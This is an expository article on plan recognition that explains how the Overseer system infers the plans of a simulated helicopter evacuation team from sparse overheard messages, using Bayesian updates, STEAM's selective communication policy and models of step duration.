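# Inferring Agents' Plans from Selective and Incomplete Messages

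## What is being inferred, and why is so little of it observed?

Plan recognition is the inference of what an agent is doing, and what it will do next, from evidence about its behaviour. It is the inverse of planning, since the observer starts from some actions and looks for the plan behind them instead of starting from a goal and looking for actions that will reach it. Researchers first worked on it for particular purposes, such as programs that interpret stories or help people use a computer. In all of these uses, the observer has only what Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, calls an "impoverished and fragmented" description. The evidence is thinnest when the agents work out of sight and the observer can only listen to the occasional messages between them.

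Goal recognition is a narrower task than plan recognition. The observer picks the agent's goal from a list of candidates; *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) defines the ideal solution as the single correct hidden goal. Plan recognition also covers the sequence of steps the agent intends to take to reach the goal, as Albrecht and Stone (2017) explain in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*. Some authors write "plan recognition" when they mean inferring goals. The difference matters for teams on a known mission. If everyone knows that the helicopters are out to evacuate civilians, the observer only needs to infer how far they have got.

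In 1981 Cohen, Perrault and Allen drew another distinction, between keyhole and intended recognition. In keyhole recognition, the agent acts without taking the observer into account. In intended recognition, it chooses its actions so that the observer will understand them, as a speaker does for a listener. According to Albrecht and Stone, the vast majority of current methods are for the keyhole case. Overhearing, which means observing messages that agents send one another for their own purposes, is also a keyhole case, though it fits a little awkwardly because the sender does want its teammates to understand the message. The sender also leaves out whatever its teammates already know.

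### Plan libraries and hypotheses

An observer needs possible plans to compare with the evidence. A plan library is a stored description of the plans the agents may follow, usually with each large plan broken down into ordered steps. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) lists libraries as one of the two prevalent approaches. In the other, the observer stores no plans and instead runs a planning algorithm to generate candidates as they become relevant. A library suits settings where a designer can write down in advance all the ways of achieving a goal. Kautz accepts that a recogniser of this kind can therefore identify stereotyped behaviour but not truly idiosyncratic behaviour.

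Kautz illustrates the idea with a library of four plans. Hiking involves going to the woods, hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank, and cashing a cheque involves only going to the bank. If the observer sees someone get a gun, there are two hypotheses, or complete accounts of what the agent is doing, because two of the plans include that step. Under Kautz's theory, the observer concludes that the person is either hunting or robbing a bank. Even this conclusion assumes that the library is complete, so that nobody gets a gun for a reason outside it.

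Now the same person goes to a bank. A robbery would explain both observations, but so would a hunting trip with a stop to cash a cheque. In 1986, Kautz and Allen proposed that the observer should choose the smallest set of top-level plans that explains everything seen. Their article framed the discussion from then on, according to *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999). Under their rule, the observer infers a robbery because it is a single plan, while hunting and cashing a cheque are two.

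### From the simplest explanation to the most probable one

That conclusion does not account for how rare bank robberies are. Charniak and Goldman argued, most fully in a 1993 article, that plan recognition means finding the best explanation and that probability is the right tool for doing so. Kautz had already conceded the point about rarity, saying that a major strength of the probabilistic approach is that it can represent some plans as more likely than others from the outset.

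The tool is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence e,

P(H | e) = P(e | H) × P(H) / Σ P(e | H′) × P(H′),

where the sum runs over all the competing hypotheses H′, including H. P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence came in. P(e | H) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The denominator only makes the results add up to 1.

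Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose that on a given day 1 person in 100 goes hunting and 1 in 100,000 robs a bank. Both plans require a gun, so P(e | H) is 1 for each, and after seeing the gun the observer should give hunting a probability of about 0.999 and robbery about 0.001. These two numbers form a small belief state, which is the observer's probabilities over plan steps at one moment, given all the evidence so far. A belief state supplies the priors for the next piece of evidence, which here is a trip to the bank. Suppose 1 hunter in 20 stops to cash a cheque, while every bank robber goes to a bank. The products are 0.999 × 0.05, or about 0.05, for hunting and 0.001 × 1 for robbery. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.98 for hunting and 0.02 for robbery. Hunting is still far more likely, even though the trip to the bank has made robbery about twenty times more probable than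 before.

The older criterion, a preference for minimal explanations, is a special case of Bayesian inference. Goldman and colleagues note that Bayesian inference supports this preference when the hypotheses are otherwise equally likely. It also provides a way to choose between explanations of the same size when one is more common than the other.

A reader of fiction would have inferred robbery at once. People jump to conclusions more readily in stories than in life, and *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* (Charniak and Goldman, 1989) reproduces both kinds of response in one probabilistic model by changing a single number, the prior probability that two things are the same thing. *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) describes the general procedure. A set of rules turns facts about the world into a Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain events and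 the dependencies between them, and the program then evaluates the network to find the most probable plans.

This kind of network suits a story because a story ends. If an agent keeps acting, observations accumulate and the network eventually becomes too large to compute with, as Pynadath and Wellman (2000) point out in *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition*. The usual remedy is to carry forward only a belief state that summarises the past, although even this can be too slow in its most general form.

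Most of this early work was also limited by assuming that the observer sees every action the agent takes, as Geib and Goldman (2001) observed in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*. They were concerned with computer intruders who hide their tracks, but most of an agent's actions can go unseen even when the agent is not hostile or secretive.

### A simulated evacuation

The following sections share a running example, a friendly team whose owners wanted to know what it was doing. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a simulation in which 11 to 20 software agents evacuate civilians from a threatened location. A human commander enters the positions of the stranded civilians and of the safe areas. Simulated helicopters then fly a coordinated mission to fetch the civilians, while other agents look up enemy threats and plan routes around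 them. The 11-agent version had eight helicopter pilots, a route planner, an agent that gathered information, and one that took the commander's input. Four research groups had built these agents separately, without this task in mind. An integration system called Teamcore joined them by giving each agent a proxy, a companion program that handled coordination with the other proxies.

The proxies followed a shared script with three parts. The first is a team hierarchy, which divides the whole team into subteams and finally into individuals. For instance, the Task Force contains the Flight Team, which contains the Transport and Escort subteams. The second is a plan hierarchy, a library of plans that break down into ordered subplans. The third assigns teams to plans. The table shows a fragment, with assignments from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Monitoring Deployed Agent Teams* (2001).

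| Plan | Part of | Carried out by |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | (top level) | Task Force |
| Process-Orders | Evacuate | Task Force |
| Execute-Mission | Evacuate | Task Force |
| Fly-Flight-Plan | Execute-Mission | Flight Team |
| Landing-Zone-Maneuvers | Execute-Mission | Flight Team |
| Transport-Operations | Landing-Zone-Maneuvers | Transport |
| Escort-Operations | Landing-Zone-Maneuvers | Escort |

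An agent's state at any moment is a path through this hierarchy from top to bottom. For example, a transport pilot at the landing zone is executing Evacuate, Execute-Mission, Landing-Zone-Maneuvers and Transport-Operations at once, along with some smaller step below them. The full script has about 40 team plans, but agents repeat some of them, so a single agent may go through hundreds of steps in one run.

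The operator who wants to monitor the team also wrote the script, which serves as the plan library. This largely answers a common objection to plan recognition, that nobody has a correct plan library available.

The operator asks about what the agents are doing now and what may happen next. *A Fly on the Wall* (2000), by Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, describes a precursor of the system and gives two example questions. One is which plan the whole team is now executing, so that the operator can check that it is making adequate progress. The other is how likely a subteam is to fail in its role, so that someone can step in beforehand. The operator may also ask which step is likely to come next, and may ask any of these questions about the team, a subteam or one agent. All of them are online queries, which must be answered while the agents are still acting. During trial runs with agents in several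 US states, operators without a tool for this sometimes resorted to what Kaminka and colleagues call "a series of frantic phone calls" to find out whether the system was working.

### Why the agents say so little

An alternative to inferring agents' plans is to have the agents report them. For 11 agents and a 15-minute run, Kaminka and colleagues estimated that regular state reports, at the time resolution they needed, would take about 50,000 messages, or roughly five a second from each agent. With 20 agents, the total would nearly double. If the 11 agents reported only the start and end of each plan, they would send about 2,000 messages, compared with the roughly 100 they exchanged in ordinary operation.

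Apart from the demand on bandwidth, having the agents report more would have meant modifying them. They were already running in several laboratories and universities, their timing was delicate, and each new monitoring need would have required another change. So the researchers built Overseer, a program that infers the agents' plans from the 100 or so messages they already send, with an average accuracy of 84% in its main tests.

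The figure of 100 results from a deliberate policy. Each proxy ran STEAM, a general model of teamwork that Tambe (1997) presents in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*. STEAM builds on the theory of joint intentions, under which team members may drop a shared plan only when they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. An agent that privately discovers that the plan is over must therefore make sure the others know. Tambe wanted such a rule because, in an earlier helicopter simulation that lacked one, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position.

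The most cautious reading of the theory suggests that agents send a message every time a plan starts or ends. Pynadath and Tambe's *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2002) describes an earlier system by Jennings that worked somewhat like this, in which agents announced that they had achieved the joint goal as soon as they believed it. But the theory requires mutual belief, and a message is only one way to establish it. Teammates who can see for themselves that the plan has ended don't need a message.

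STEAM makes the choice by comparing expected costs. Let B be the team's reward for ending a plan, C<sub>c</sub> the cost of a message, and C<sub>mt</sub> the penalty if the members fall out of step because some of them do not know that the plan is over. Let τ be the probability that they do not already know. Sending the message is worth B − C<sub>c</sub>, and keeping quiet is worth B − τC<sub>mt</sub>. The agent therefore sends the message only if

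τ × C<sub>mt</sub> > C<sub>c</sub>.

The agents apply a similar test to messages that commit the team to a new plan. In practice they use rough values (low, medium or high). In good visibility, pilots do not announce that they have reached a waypoint, because the others have probably noticed and little harm is done if they have not. They do announce enemy tanks, even though the others may well have seen them, because the harm would be serious if they had not.

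Tambe compared this policy with two cruder ones in a simulated helicopter attack. Agents that always communicated sent 10 to 20 times as many messages to do the same job, and with more than six of them the simulation could no longer run in real time. Agents that communicated very little got stuck on the way to the battle position. The selective team completed its mission under all six sets of conditions tested and adjusted to them. In poor visibility, for example, its pilots began to announce waypoints. The reduction in the evacuation, from about 2,000 messages to 100, was about 20-fold, at the upper end of the range in the helicopter simulation.

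STEAM estimates τ on the assumption that teammates in the same place can see the same things. The steps that agents leave unannounced are often obvious to everyone on the spot, but an eavesdropper hundreds of miles away cannot see them and has to infer them.

### Three ways to be left in the dark

In one message from the log, dated 17 September 1999, the agent that handles the commander's input tells the whole task force to terminate a plan, determine-number-of-helos, because the number of helicopters has been settled. In another, sent 2 minutes and 41 seconds later, a proxy asks a subteam of the escorts to commit to the plan prepare-to-execute-mission. Each message names a plan and shows whether it is starting or ending, but neither gives the position of the transport helicopters or how long the new plan will last.

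Kaminka and colleagues assume that such messages are truthful, which is reasonable when the agents are addressing their teammates. Uncertainty still remains, for three separate reasons.

The agents usually did not announce their steps. Overseer detected an average of one message for every 20 changes of state among the individual agents, and some agents sent only one or two messages in an entire run. The agents rarely announced both the start and the end of the same plan. When a message did mark the end of a plan, it usually came only from the first agent to find a reason for stopping, and the rest of the team changed course without sending messages.

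The observer may also miss an announcement that an agent did make, because networks lose and delay messages. To the observer, this looks the same as a step that nobody announced, but it calls for a different correction. Whether agents announce a step depends on their policy, which the observer can hope to learn, whereas any message can be lost. To test the effect of such losses, the researchers hid a random 10% of messages from Overseer but delivered all of them to the team.

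Finally, a message may fit more than one step. The plan land-troops occurs twice in the evacuation, once when the transports pick people up and again when they set them down, and the same message starts it both times. If the transports announce land-troops after several minutes of silence, the observer cannot tell from the message alone whether the civilians are about to board or have already reached safety.

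## What does an overheard message reveal about its sender?

If an observer overhears a transport pilot announce the start of the land-troops plan, the observer still has to work out which of the plan's two occurrences has begun. If the pilot announces the end of a plan, the observer learns that the pilot has moved on, but not to which step. Overseer reduces both uncertainties by combining the message with its earlier beliefs about the pilot and with agents' habits in previous runs.

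In its simplest form, Overseer infers each agent's plan separately. It keeps a recogniser for each agent, which is a copy of the plan hierarchy with probabilities attached. The recogniser uses only the messages that agent sends.

### The sender's possible states

Kaminka and colleagues divide time into short ticks, about 900 in an average run. The variable X<sub>t</sub> is true if the agent is executing plan X at tick t, and false otherwise. Several variables are true at once, one for each plan on the agent's current path through the hierarchy.

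Another variable, done(X, t), is true if the agent was executing X at tick t − 1 and has finished it by tick t. With this variable the observer can separate an agent that is still executing X from one that is blocked, meaning that it has finished X but has not begun the next step. An agent may be blocked because it is busy sending a message. The observer keeps two numbers for each plan:

b(X, executing) = P(X<sub>t</sub> and not done(X, t+1) | E)

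b(X, blocked) = P(X<sub>t</sub> and done(X, t+1) | E),

where E is all the evidence so far.

The blocked state is important for steps that agents always announce before beginning. If the observer has heard no message, the agent may have finished the previous step but cannot have begun the new one. The observer's belief that the agent is in the blocked state therefore grows until a message arrives.

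Some links between plans run from a plan to its first steps, and others run from a step to the steps that may follow it. The links between successive steps can form loops, so an agent may repeat a step or a whole sequence. A plan that occurs in two places in the hierarchy has a separate variable for each place, so land-troops has one variable for the pick-up and another for the set-down.

### Habits counted from earlier runs

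Each link from a step W to a possible next step X has two probabilities. The transition probability, π(W,X), is the probability that X comes next once W has ended. The message probability, μ(W,X), is the probability that a message accompanies the change from W to X.

Both π and μ can be calculated from counts. Suppose that in earlier runs an agent finished W 40 times, went on to X in 30 of those cases, and announced the change in 24 of those 30. Then π(W,X) is 30/40, or 0.75, and μ(W,X) is 24/30, or 0.8. To calculate π this way, the observer needs a record of the agents' steps in those runs, including the ones they did not announce.

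Kaminka and colleagues also tried a cruder way to estimate μ. Overseer recorded which plans the agents announced during a run, and whether they announced the start or the end, and predicted the same announcements in other runs. This gave a useful picture of the team's habits, but these counts can rest on very few examples because some agents rarely sent messages. Zero counts are especially risky because if an agent has never announced a particular change, μ is 0, and the first such announcement may lead the observer to rule out the step that produced it. Replacing zeros with a small positive number would avoid this.

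### When the sender announces a start

Suppose the observer overhears a message that X has started. The agent must have come from one of the steps that can precede X. For any one predecessor W, three things must be true: the agent had finished W and was blocked, it chose X as its next step, and it sent a message about the change. The probability of all three is

P(msg, X<sub>t+1</sub>, W<sub>t</sub>, done(W, t+1) | E) = μ(W,X) × π(W,X) × b(W, blocked).

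The agent can have come from only one predecessor, so the observer adds up the results for all of them:

P(X<sub>t+1</sub> | msg, E) ∝ Σ<sub>W</sub> μ(W,X) × π(W,X) × b(W, blocked).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Bayes' rule also divides the sum by P(msg | E), the overall probability of the message, but the observer can leave this out and rescale the results at the end because it is the same for every candidate X. Cases in which the agent was still executing W add nothing to the sum, because an agent cannot go on from a step it has not finished.

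If the message fits only one place in the hierarchy, the observer sets the probability of that step to 1 without further calculation. Land-troops fits two places, the pick-up and the set-down. Suppose, for simplicity, that each has a single predecessor. The observer gives a probability of 0.3 to the pilot being blocked just before the pick-up, 0.1 to its being blocked just before the set-down, and 0.6 to states from which it could not have started land-troops immediately. Suppose also that the pick-up always follows its predecessor, that the set-down follows its predecessor half the time, and that pilots always announce both.

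| Occurrence of land-troops | b(W, blocked) | π | μ | Product | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-up | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Set-down | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The pilot has told the truth, but its message describes two steps equally well. The observer considers the pick-up six times as likely as the other step only because of its prior beliefs and π.

The message probability can reverse this preference. If pilots announced only one pick-up in ten but still announced every set-down, the products would be 0.03 and 0.05. The set-down would then be more likely, with a probability of about 0.63, because an announcement is stronger evidence for steps that agents usually announce.

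In the 2001 version of Overseer, Kaminka and colleagues handled start messages differently, weighting each candidate step by the observer's existing belief that the agent was already executing it. This rule fails for steps that agents always announce, because the observer gives such a step no probability before the announcement. In the example above, both occurrences of land-troops would have had a weight of zero. The 2002 rule avoids this problem by using the belief that has built up in the blocked predecessors.

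### When the sender announces an end

If the message announces the end of X, the observer looks at the steps that can follow X. For each possible successor Y,

P(Y<sub>t+1</sub> | msg, E) ∝ μ(X,Y) × π(X,Y) × b(X, blocked).

When X occurs only once in the hierarchy, b(X, blocked) is the same for every successor and cancels out, so only π and μ matter. Suppose a pilot who finishes one leg of a flight goes on to the next leg nine times in ten and otherwise takes evasive action. The pilot announces a tenth of the routine changes and nine-tenths of the evasive ones, so the product of π and μ is 0.09 in both cases. A message that reports only the end of the leg therefore raises the probability of evasive action from one in ten to one in two.

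If the pilot announces the end of land-troops, the observer does not know which occurrence has ended or what comes next, so it must compute a separate product for each successor of each occurrence.

Some messages contain more information than Overseer uses. Tambe quotes one from the helicopter simulation in which a pilot reports ending the flight plan to evade a tank and gives the tank's position and direction. Overseer's formula uses only the plan's name and whether it is starting or ending. An observer that also used the stated reason could have inferred the evasive action directly.

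### Updating the rest of the hierarchy

Once the observer has all the products, it normalises them by dividing each by their total, so that they add up to 1. Only competing alternatives have to share this total. A step and the larger plan that contains it do not compete, since the agent executes both at once. If a message provides evidence for both, Overseer relies on the more specific evidence about the step.

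Overseer then spreads the new probabilities upwards and downwards. Evidence that the agent is executing a step is also evidence that it is executing the plan that contains it, so each plan receives the combined probability of its steps. To spread probability downwards, Overseer assumes that an agent starting a plan immediately starts one of its first steps. It divides the probability equally among the possible first steps, although a designer who knew that some were more common could change the shares.

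At the start of a run, for instance, Overseer assigns a probability of 1 to Evacuate and to its first step, Process-Orders. If a helicopter pilot then announces the start of Fly-Flight-Plan, Overseer lowers the probability of Process-Orders to 0 and raises that of Fly-Flight-Plan to 1. It also assigns 1 to the only first step of Fly-Flight-Plan, and Evacuate stays at 1.

The published pseudocode contains two slips in this part of the procedure. In the downward pass, it adds the children's shares to the parent instead of to the children. In the upward pass, it adds a running total at each level, which can count the same evidence twice. For example, if both occurrences of land-troops had the same parent just below Evacuate, Evacuate would get a probability of 1.86. Adding only each step's new probability to each of its ancestors gives the correct value, 1.

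### What could make the answer wrong

The update depends on several assumptions, the first of which is that the messages are true. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* notes that the theory of joint intentions assumes sincerity, so an agent announces that a goal has been achieved only if it is certain of this. A sincere agent can still be mistaken, and Kaminka and colleagues accept that an erroneous message will cause a monitoring error.

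Overseer also makes the Markov assumption that the next step depends only on the current one, not on how the agent got there. Repeated steps can break this assumption. Suppose a pilot always flies three legs and then lands. Counts from earlier runs would give a probability of 2/3 for another leg and 1/3 for landing, whichever leg the pilot had just finished. An observer that counted the legs could predict the next step correctly. Giving each leg its own place in the hierarchy would solve the problem but make the hierarchy larger.

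A similar assumption for messages is that μ depends only on the step that has ended and the step that follows. This fits part of STEAM's policy quite well, because Tambe's agents consider the previous plan when deciding whether to announce a new one. If the same group has just finished a joint plan and has only one possible next step, its members are probably already committed to that step and have little reason to announce it. An announcement is more likely if only some of them took part in the previous plan, or if they have several equally good options.

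Whether an agent sends a message also depends on visibility and the cost of the message, which can change while the steps stay the same, as when pilots fly into fog. An agent that has lost all its teammates stops sending messages. In one evacuation run where agents failed, the team sent messages about the failures instead of its usual announcements. Values of μ learned from successful runs are a poor guide in such cases.

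Lost messages matter less at this stage than when the observer has to interpret silence. If the network loses 10% of all messages at random, every μ falls by the same proportion, and the reduction cancels out when the observer rescales the products.

Finally, this version of Overseer assumes that the agents are independent, so a message from one pilot reveals nothing about the others. The assumption is plainly false for a team whose members send messages to stay together, and Overseer drops it when monitoring the team as a whole.

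### Watching agents that cannot communicate

Agents may have no messages to overhear if radio interference makes communication unreliable or hostile agents are nearby (Huber and Durfee, 1995, *Deciding When to Commit To Action During Observation-based Coordination*). Teammates must then infer each other's plans from what they can see. *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (Huber, Durfee and Wellman, 1994) describes a program for this purpose that converts plans into belief networks, or Bayesian networks. As in Overseer, designers wrote the plans for the agents to execute, here in the language of the Procedural Reasoning System, a general-purpose planner.

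The program creates a variable for the goal of a plan and another for each action or subgoal inside it. It draws arrows from the goal to the actions, because adopting the goal leads an agent to take them, and between successive actions to show their order. If the plan offers a choice between two courses of action, the program links the first step of each so that belief in one reduces belief in the other. It treats subgoals like goals, so the network has the same layered structure as the plan.

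The plans do not contain the probabilities that the network needs. Huber and colleagues suggest that a designer could estimate them, count how often each action serves each goal in the written plans, or count goals and actions in real runs. If none of this information is available, the program can treat the alternatives as equally likely.

In one example, two agents on a reconnaissance task take turns moving forward while the other keeps watch from a hiding place. When the watching agent sees its partner arrive at the next stop on the route, the network gives a probability of 0.80 that the partner is making or has completed its planned move, and 0.58 that it is dealing or has dealt with an enemy. The second figure is high partly because the designers gave that goal a high prior. If the partner then takes cover, the probabilities change to 1.00 and 0.38. If it had instead gone off in another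 direction and entered some foliage, the network would have given a probability of 0.97 that it was hiding or had hidden, and 0.64 that it had detected an enemy. The watching agent would then conclude that it should go to help.

In this network, each action has an additional evidence variable that represents how reliably an observation indicates the action, since a watcher may misjudge what it sees. Overseer has no equivalent because it takes each message as certain evidence of a start or an end. However, Huber and colleagues' program could not yet handle repeated steps, which Overseer represents as loops.

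Their network also includes variables for the context in which an agent would adopt a plan, such as the presence of an enemy. Overseer's π and μ have no such variables. If μ depended on visibility, for example, the observer could expect more announcements when it knew that pilots were flying into fog.

Watching an agent's every movement can also lead an observer to the wrong conclusion. In their 1995 experiments, Huber and Durfee used a simpler network to infer where an agent was going on a simulated grid. They set its probabilities by assuming the agent would travel in a straight line, so a detour around an obstacle could mislead the observer as easily as a deliberate feint.

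## What can be inferred from silence?

An agent that sends only one or two messages in a run keeps flying, landing and picking people up while it is silent. If an observer updated its beliefs only when it heard a message, they would soon be badly out of date. Overseer therefore updates its beliefs about every agent at every tick, whether or not a message arrives.

To infer from silence whether an agent has finished a step, an observer needs to estimate how long each step takes and, from that, how likely the agent is to have finished. The observer also needs the message probability μ, because silence is stronger evidence that a step is unfinished when agents usually announce that step.

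### How belief moves when nothing is heard

Kaminka and colleagues give each step X at the bottom of the hierarchy a mean duration, 1/λ, which they take from experts or from earlier runs. They treat the actual duration as an exponential random variable. If the agent is executing X now, the probability that it finishes within the next tick is then

1 − e<sup>−λ</sup>,

no matter how long it has been executing X already. A tick is roughly a second. For a step with a mean duration of 60 seconds, λ is 1/60 and the probability of finishing is about 0.0165 in each tick.

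The amount of belief that leaves the executing state of X in one tick is

out(X) = b(X, executing) × (1 − e<sup>−λ</sup>).

A larger plan has no duration of its own, because it ends when its last step ends. Overseer processes the steps before the plans that contain them, so that it can pass the finished share up to those plans.

An agent that has finished X may go on to a successor Y without a message. For this to happen, it must choose Y, with probability π(X,Y), and make the change silently, with probability 1 − μ(X,Y). Adding up the products for all the successors gives the overall probability that an agent finishing X moves on in silence:

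η(X) = Σ<sub>Y</sub> (1 − μ(X,Y)) × π(X,Y).

Dividing one successor's product by this total gives the probability of that successor, given that the agent has finished X and moved on without a message:

P(Y<sub>t+1</sub> | X<sub>t</sub>, done(X, t+1), no msg) = (1 − μ(X,Y)) × π(X,Y) / η(X).

The pilot in the earlier example flies another leg nine times in ten and announces a tenth of those changes. The rest of the time, the pilot takes evasive action and announces nine-tenths of those changes. The products for unannounced changes are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for another leg and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for evasive action, and their sum, η, is 0.82. If the pilot has made a change without announcing it, the probability of evasive action is 0.01/0.82, or about 1 in 80, compared with one in two after an announcement.

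Overseer now divides the finished share. The part that goes to each successor is

out(X) × (1 − μ(X,Y)) × π(X,Y),

and the part that stays behind as blocked is

out(X) × (1 − η(X)).

The parts add up to out(X), so the update neither creates nor destroys probability.

The published pseudocode instead computes the blocked part as out − η, which does not conserve probability. With a belief of 1 in a 60-second step and η = 0.1, this changes the blocked belief by 0.0165 − 0.1, giving a negative probability. The correct increase is 0.0165 × 0.9, or about 0.015. The two expressions agree only when η is 0 (agents announce every change) or out is 1. The pseudocode also resets all old beliefs to zero at the start of each tick instead of carrying them forward, and it omits the factor out(X) when it passes the end of a last step up to the larger plan. The figures below use the corrected version.

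Suppose Overseer receives a message from a helicopter announcing Fly-Flight-Plan. With each tick that passes without a new message, Overseer shifts a little belief from Fly-Flight-Plan to Landing-Zone-Maneuvers and its first steps. Kaminka and colleagues assume that every plan takes at least one tick, so belief cannot move through a whole sequence of steps in one tick.

### Sixty seconds of silence

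Suppose a pilot announces the start of a step that lasts 60 seconds on average and has only one possible successor. The observer then hears nothing for 60 seconds. Under the exponential model, a step has a probability of e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.37, of lasting longer than its mean. Before treating the silence as evidence, the observer should therefore put the probability that the pilot has finished the step at about 0.63.

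| Habit of the agents | Still executing | Finished but blocked | Next step begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never announce the change (μ = 0) | 0.37 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Always announce it, and wait until they have (μ = 1) | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Announce it nine times in ten, and wait until they have (μ = 0.9) | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Always announce it and go straight on, but the network loses one message in ten | 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 |

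If agents never announce the change, an observer who hears nothing should believe that the next step has probably begun. But if they always announce it before going on, the observer can be sure that the next step has not begun.

In both of the last two rows, the observer hears about the change nine times in ten, yet the answers differ by a factor of more than two. When agents wait until they have sent their message, a silent agent that has finished its step is usually blocked. Only the tenth of agents that make the change without a message have begun the next step, so the probability that a silent agent has begun it is 0.1 × 0.63, or 0.06. The probability that the agent is still executing the original step stays at 0.37, because silence is no more likely in that state than in the blocked one.

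An agent that goes straight on is never blocked, so before accounting for the silence, the observer gives it a 0.37 probability of still executing and 0.63 of having finished. The network loses one message in ten, so the probability that the agent finished and its message was lost is 0.063. Given the silence, the probability that it has finished is therefore 0.063/(0.37 + 0.063), or about 0.15.

The gap widens as the silence continues. After five minutes, the probability that the next step has begun is still only 0.10 if agents wait, but 0.94 if they start it immediately. Hardly any 60-second step lasts five minutes under this model, so if the agent cannot be waiting, a lost message is the only likely explanation for the silence.

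The right calculation depends on why the agents pause. An agent that only has to send its own message is blocked for a moment, and the last row of the table describes it better. A helicopter that cannot leave until another agent has supplied a route may be blocked for minutes. Overseer's update always uses the waiting version. In a test with lost messages, Kaminka and colleagues lowered the probability of each predicted message from 1 to 0.9 without changing the rule, and accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the loss. Under that rule, silence alone can never raise the belief in a single successor above 0.1, so after a real loss the observer keeps favouring the old step until another message arrives. The small belief in the successor is still useful, because if it were zero, a later message announcing the end of the new step could give a product of zero for every candidate, leaving the observer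 nothing to rescale.

Engineers face the same problem with sensors that save power by transmitting only when they have something to report. *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation* (2016) notes that in one such system, the absence of an update is itself "negative information" when communication is perfect. The system does not use this information because doing so would complicate the receiver.

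*Remote State Estimation with Stochastic Event-triggered Sensor Schedule* (Xu, Mo and Xie, 2018) also covers the case where messages can be lost. If a sensor transmits on a fixed timetable, the receiver doesn't need to work out why a message is missing. If whether the sensor transmits depends on its measurement, a withheld message is evidence about that measurement but a lost one is not, so the receiver has to allow for both possibilities. Overseer's agents are like the second kind of sensor because they send messages in response to what has happened to them.

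### Why the clock is a poor guide

These figures all assume the exponential model, which has the advantage that the observer doesn't have to remember when a step began. Kaminka and colleagues call the model a strong assumption but often a good approximation. In the evacuation, however, durations varied a great deal around their means. The travelling plans took from 15 seconds to almost two minutes, depending on the route. Agents answered each other faster on a local network than across continents. The route planner normally replied within a few seconds, but if it crashed, the other agents waited a long time before giving up.

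Suppose the travelling plans had a mean duration of 60 seconds and always took between 15 seconds and two minutes. The exponential model would assign a probability of 0.22 to a flight of under 15 seconds and 0.14 to one of over two minutes, so more than a third of its probability would fall on durations that never occur. It would also assign the same chance of finishing in the next ten seconds, about 0.15, to a pilot who had just set off, whose true chance would be 0, and to one who had been flying for 110 seconds, whose true chance would be 1.

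These errors accumulate when several steps in a row go unannounced. Under the exponential model, the standard deviation of a step's duration equals its mean. Four unannounced steps with a mean of 60 seconds each would take four minutes on average, with a standard deviation of two minutes, so the observer's estimate of the current step could easily be off by one or two.

Human activities do not follow the exponential pattern either. *Hierarchical Semi-Markov Models with Duration-Aware Dynamics for Activity Sequences* (Dube, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) studied one-day diaries from 252,808 Americans. Sleep most often lasted around eight hours and cooking 20 to 30 minutes, and the chance that people would stop an activity depended heavily on how long they had been doing it. Adding the time already spent on an activity to a Markov model improved its predictions of the next ten minutes, reducing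 the average error score (the negative log of the probability given to what happened) from 0.439 to 0.426. The two models' top guesses were almost always the same, and both models guessed correctly 90.27% of the time.

Durations may matter more for overhearing than that small gain suggests. A model given someone's current activity can usually predict the next ten minutes by assuming the activity will continue. But an eavesdropper may not have known what an agent was doing for several steps, and then has to estimate the durations of all those steps together.

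A better duration model need not take much computation. In *Activity Recognition and Abnormality Detection with the Switching Hidden Semi-Markov Model*, Duong, Bui and colleagues split each activity into a short chain of phases. Each phase has a constant chance of ending, but the activity's chance of ending changes over time. If a step averaging 60 seconds consisted of three phases averaging 20 seconds each, the probability of its lasting under 15 seconds or over two minutes would fall from 0.36 to about 0.10. The observer would have to track three probabilities for the step instead of one, and the computation per update in their model grows in proportion to the number of phases.

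Duong and colleagues tested the idea on someone's morning routine in a kitchen, where the person might spend 5 to 7 seconds at the fridge and then 10 to 15 at the stove. Their model recognised activities better than either a hierarchical model without durations or a model with durations but no hierarchy. However, their cameras tracked the person continuously, so the model never had to rely on timing alone for long. Phases also describe how durations vary but not why, so an observer could not infer from them that a particular route is long or that the route planner has crashed.

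Another option is to use only limits on how long each step can take, without probabilities. *Fast and Complete Symbolic Plan Recognition*, by Avrahami-Zilberbrand, Kaminka and Zarosim, gives each step a minimum and a maximum duration. In its airport example, a passenger stands in the check-in area for a few minutes and a security guard for a few hours. The program counts how many consecutive observations fit a step. Until the count reaches the minimum, the program rules out the possibility that the agent has moved on to the next step. Once the count reaches the maximum, it rejects the hypothesis that the agent is still on the same step.

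For the travelling plans, limits of 15 seconds and two minutes would exclude the impossible durations that the exponential model allows. Between those limits, both hypotheses would remain possible and the observer could not rank them. A firm maximum would also fail when the route planner crashed, because it would exclude the true explanation, that everyone was still waiting.

### Predicting that somebody will speak

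Kaminka and colleagues kept their simple timing model and looked for better evidence in the messages. If the observer knows that a message always accompanies a certain change of plan, it can rule out the change until the message arrives, however long the step takes. In the evacuation, for instance, the team queried an information agent, Ariadne, about threats before following each route. Until Ariadne sent its message, the observer could conclude that the helicopters had not set out on a new route.

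Often the observer can predict a message but not its sender. One of the helicopters will reach the civilians first and tell the others where to find them, but it is hard to know which one. Kaminka and colleagues compare this to a search party that divides up an area. If anyone could predict which member would find the target, the whole party would go straight to that member's part of the area.

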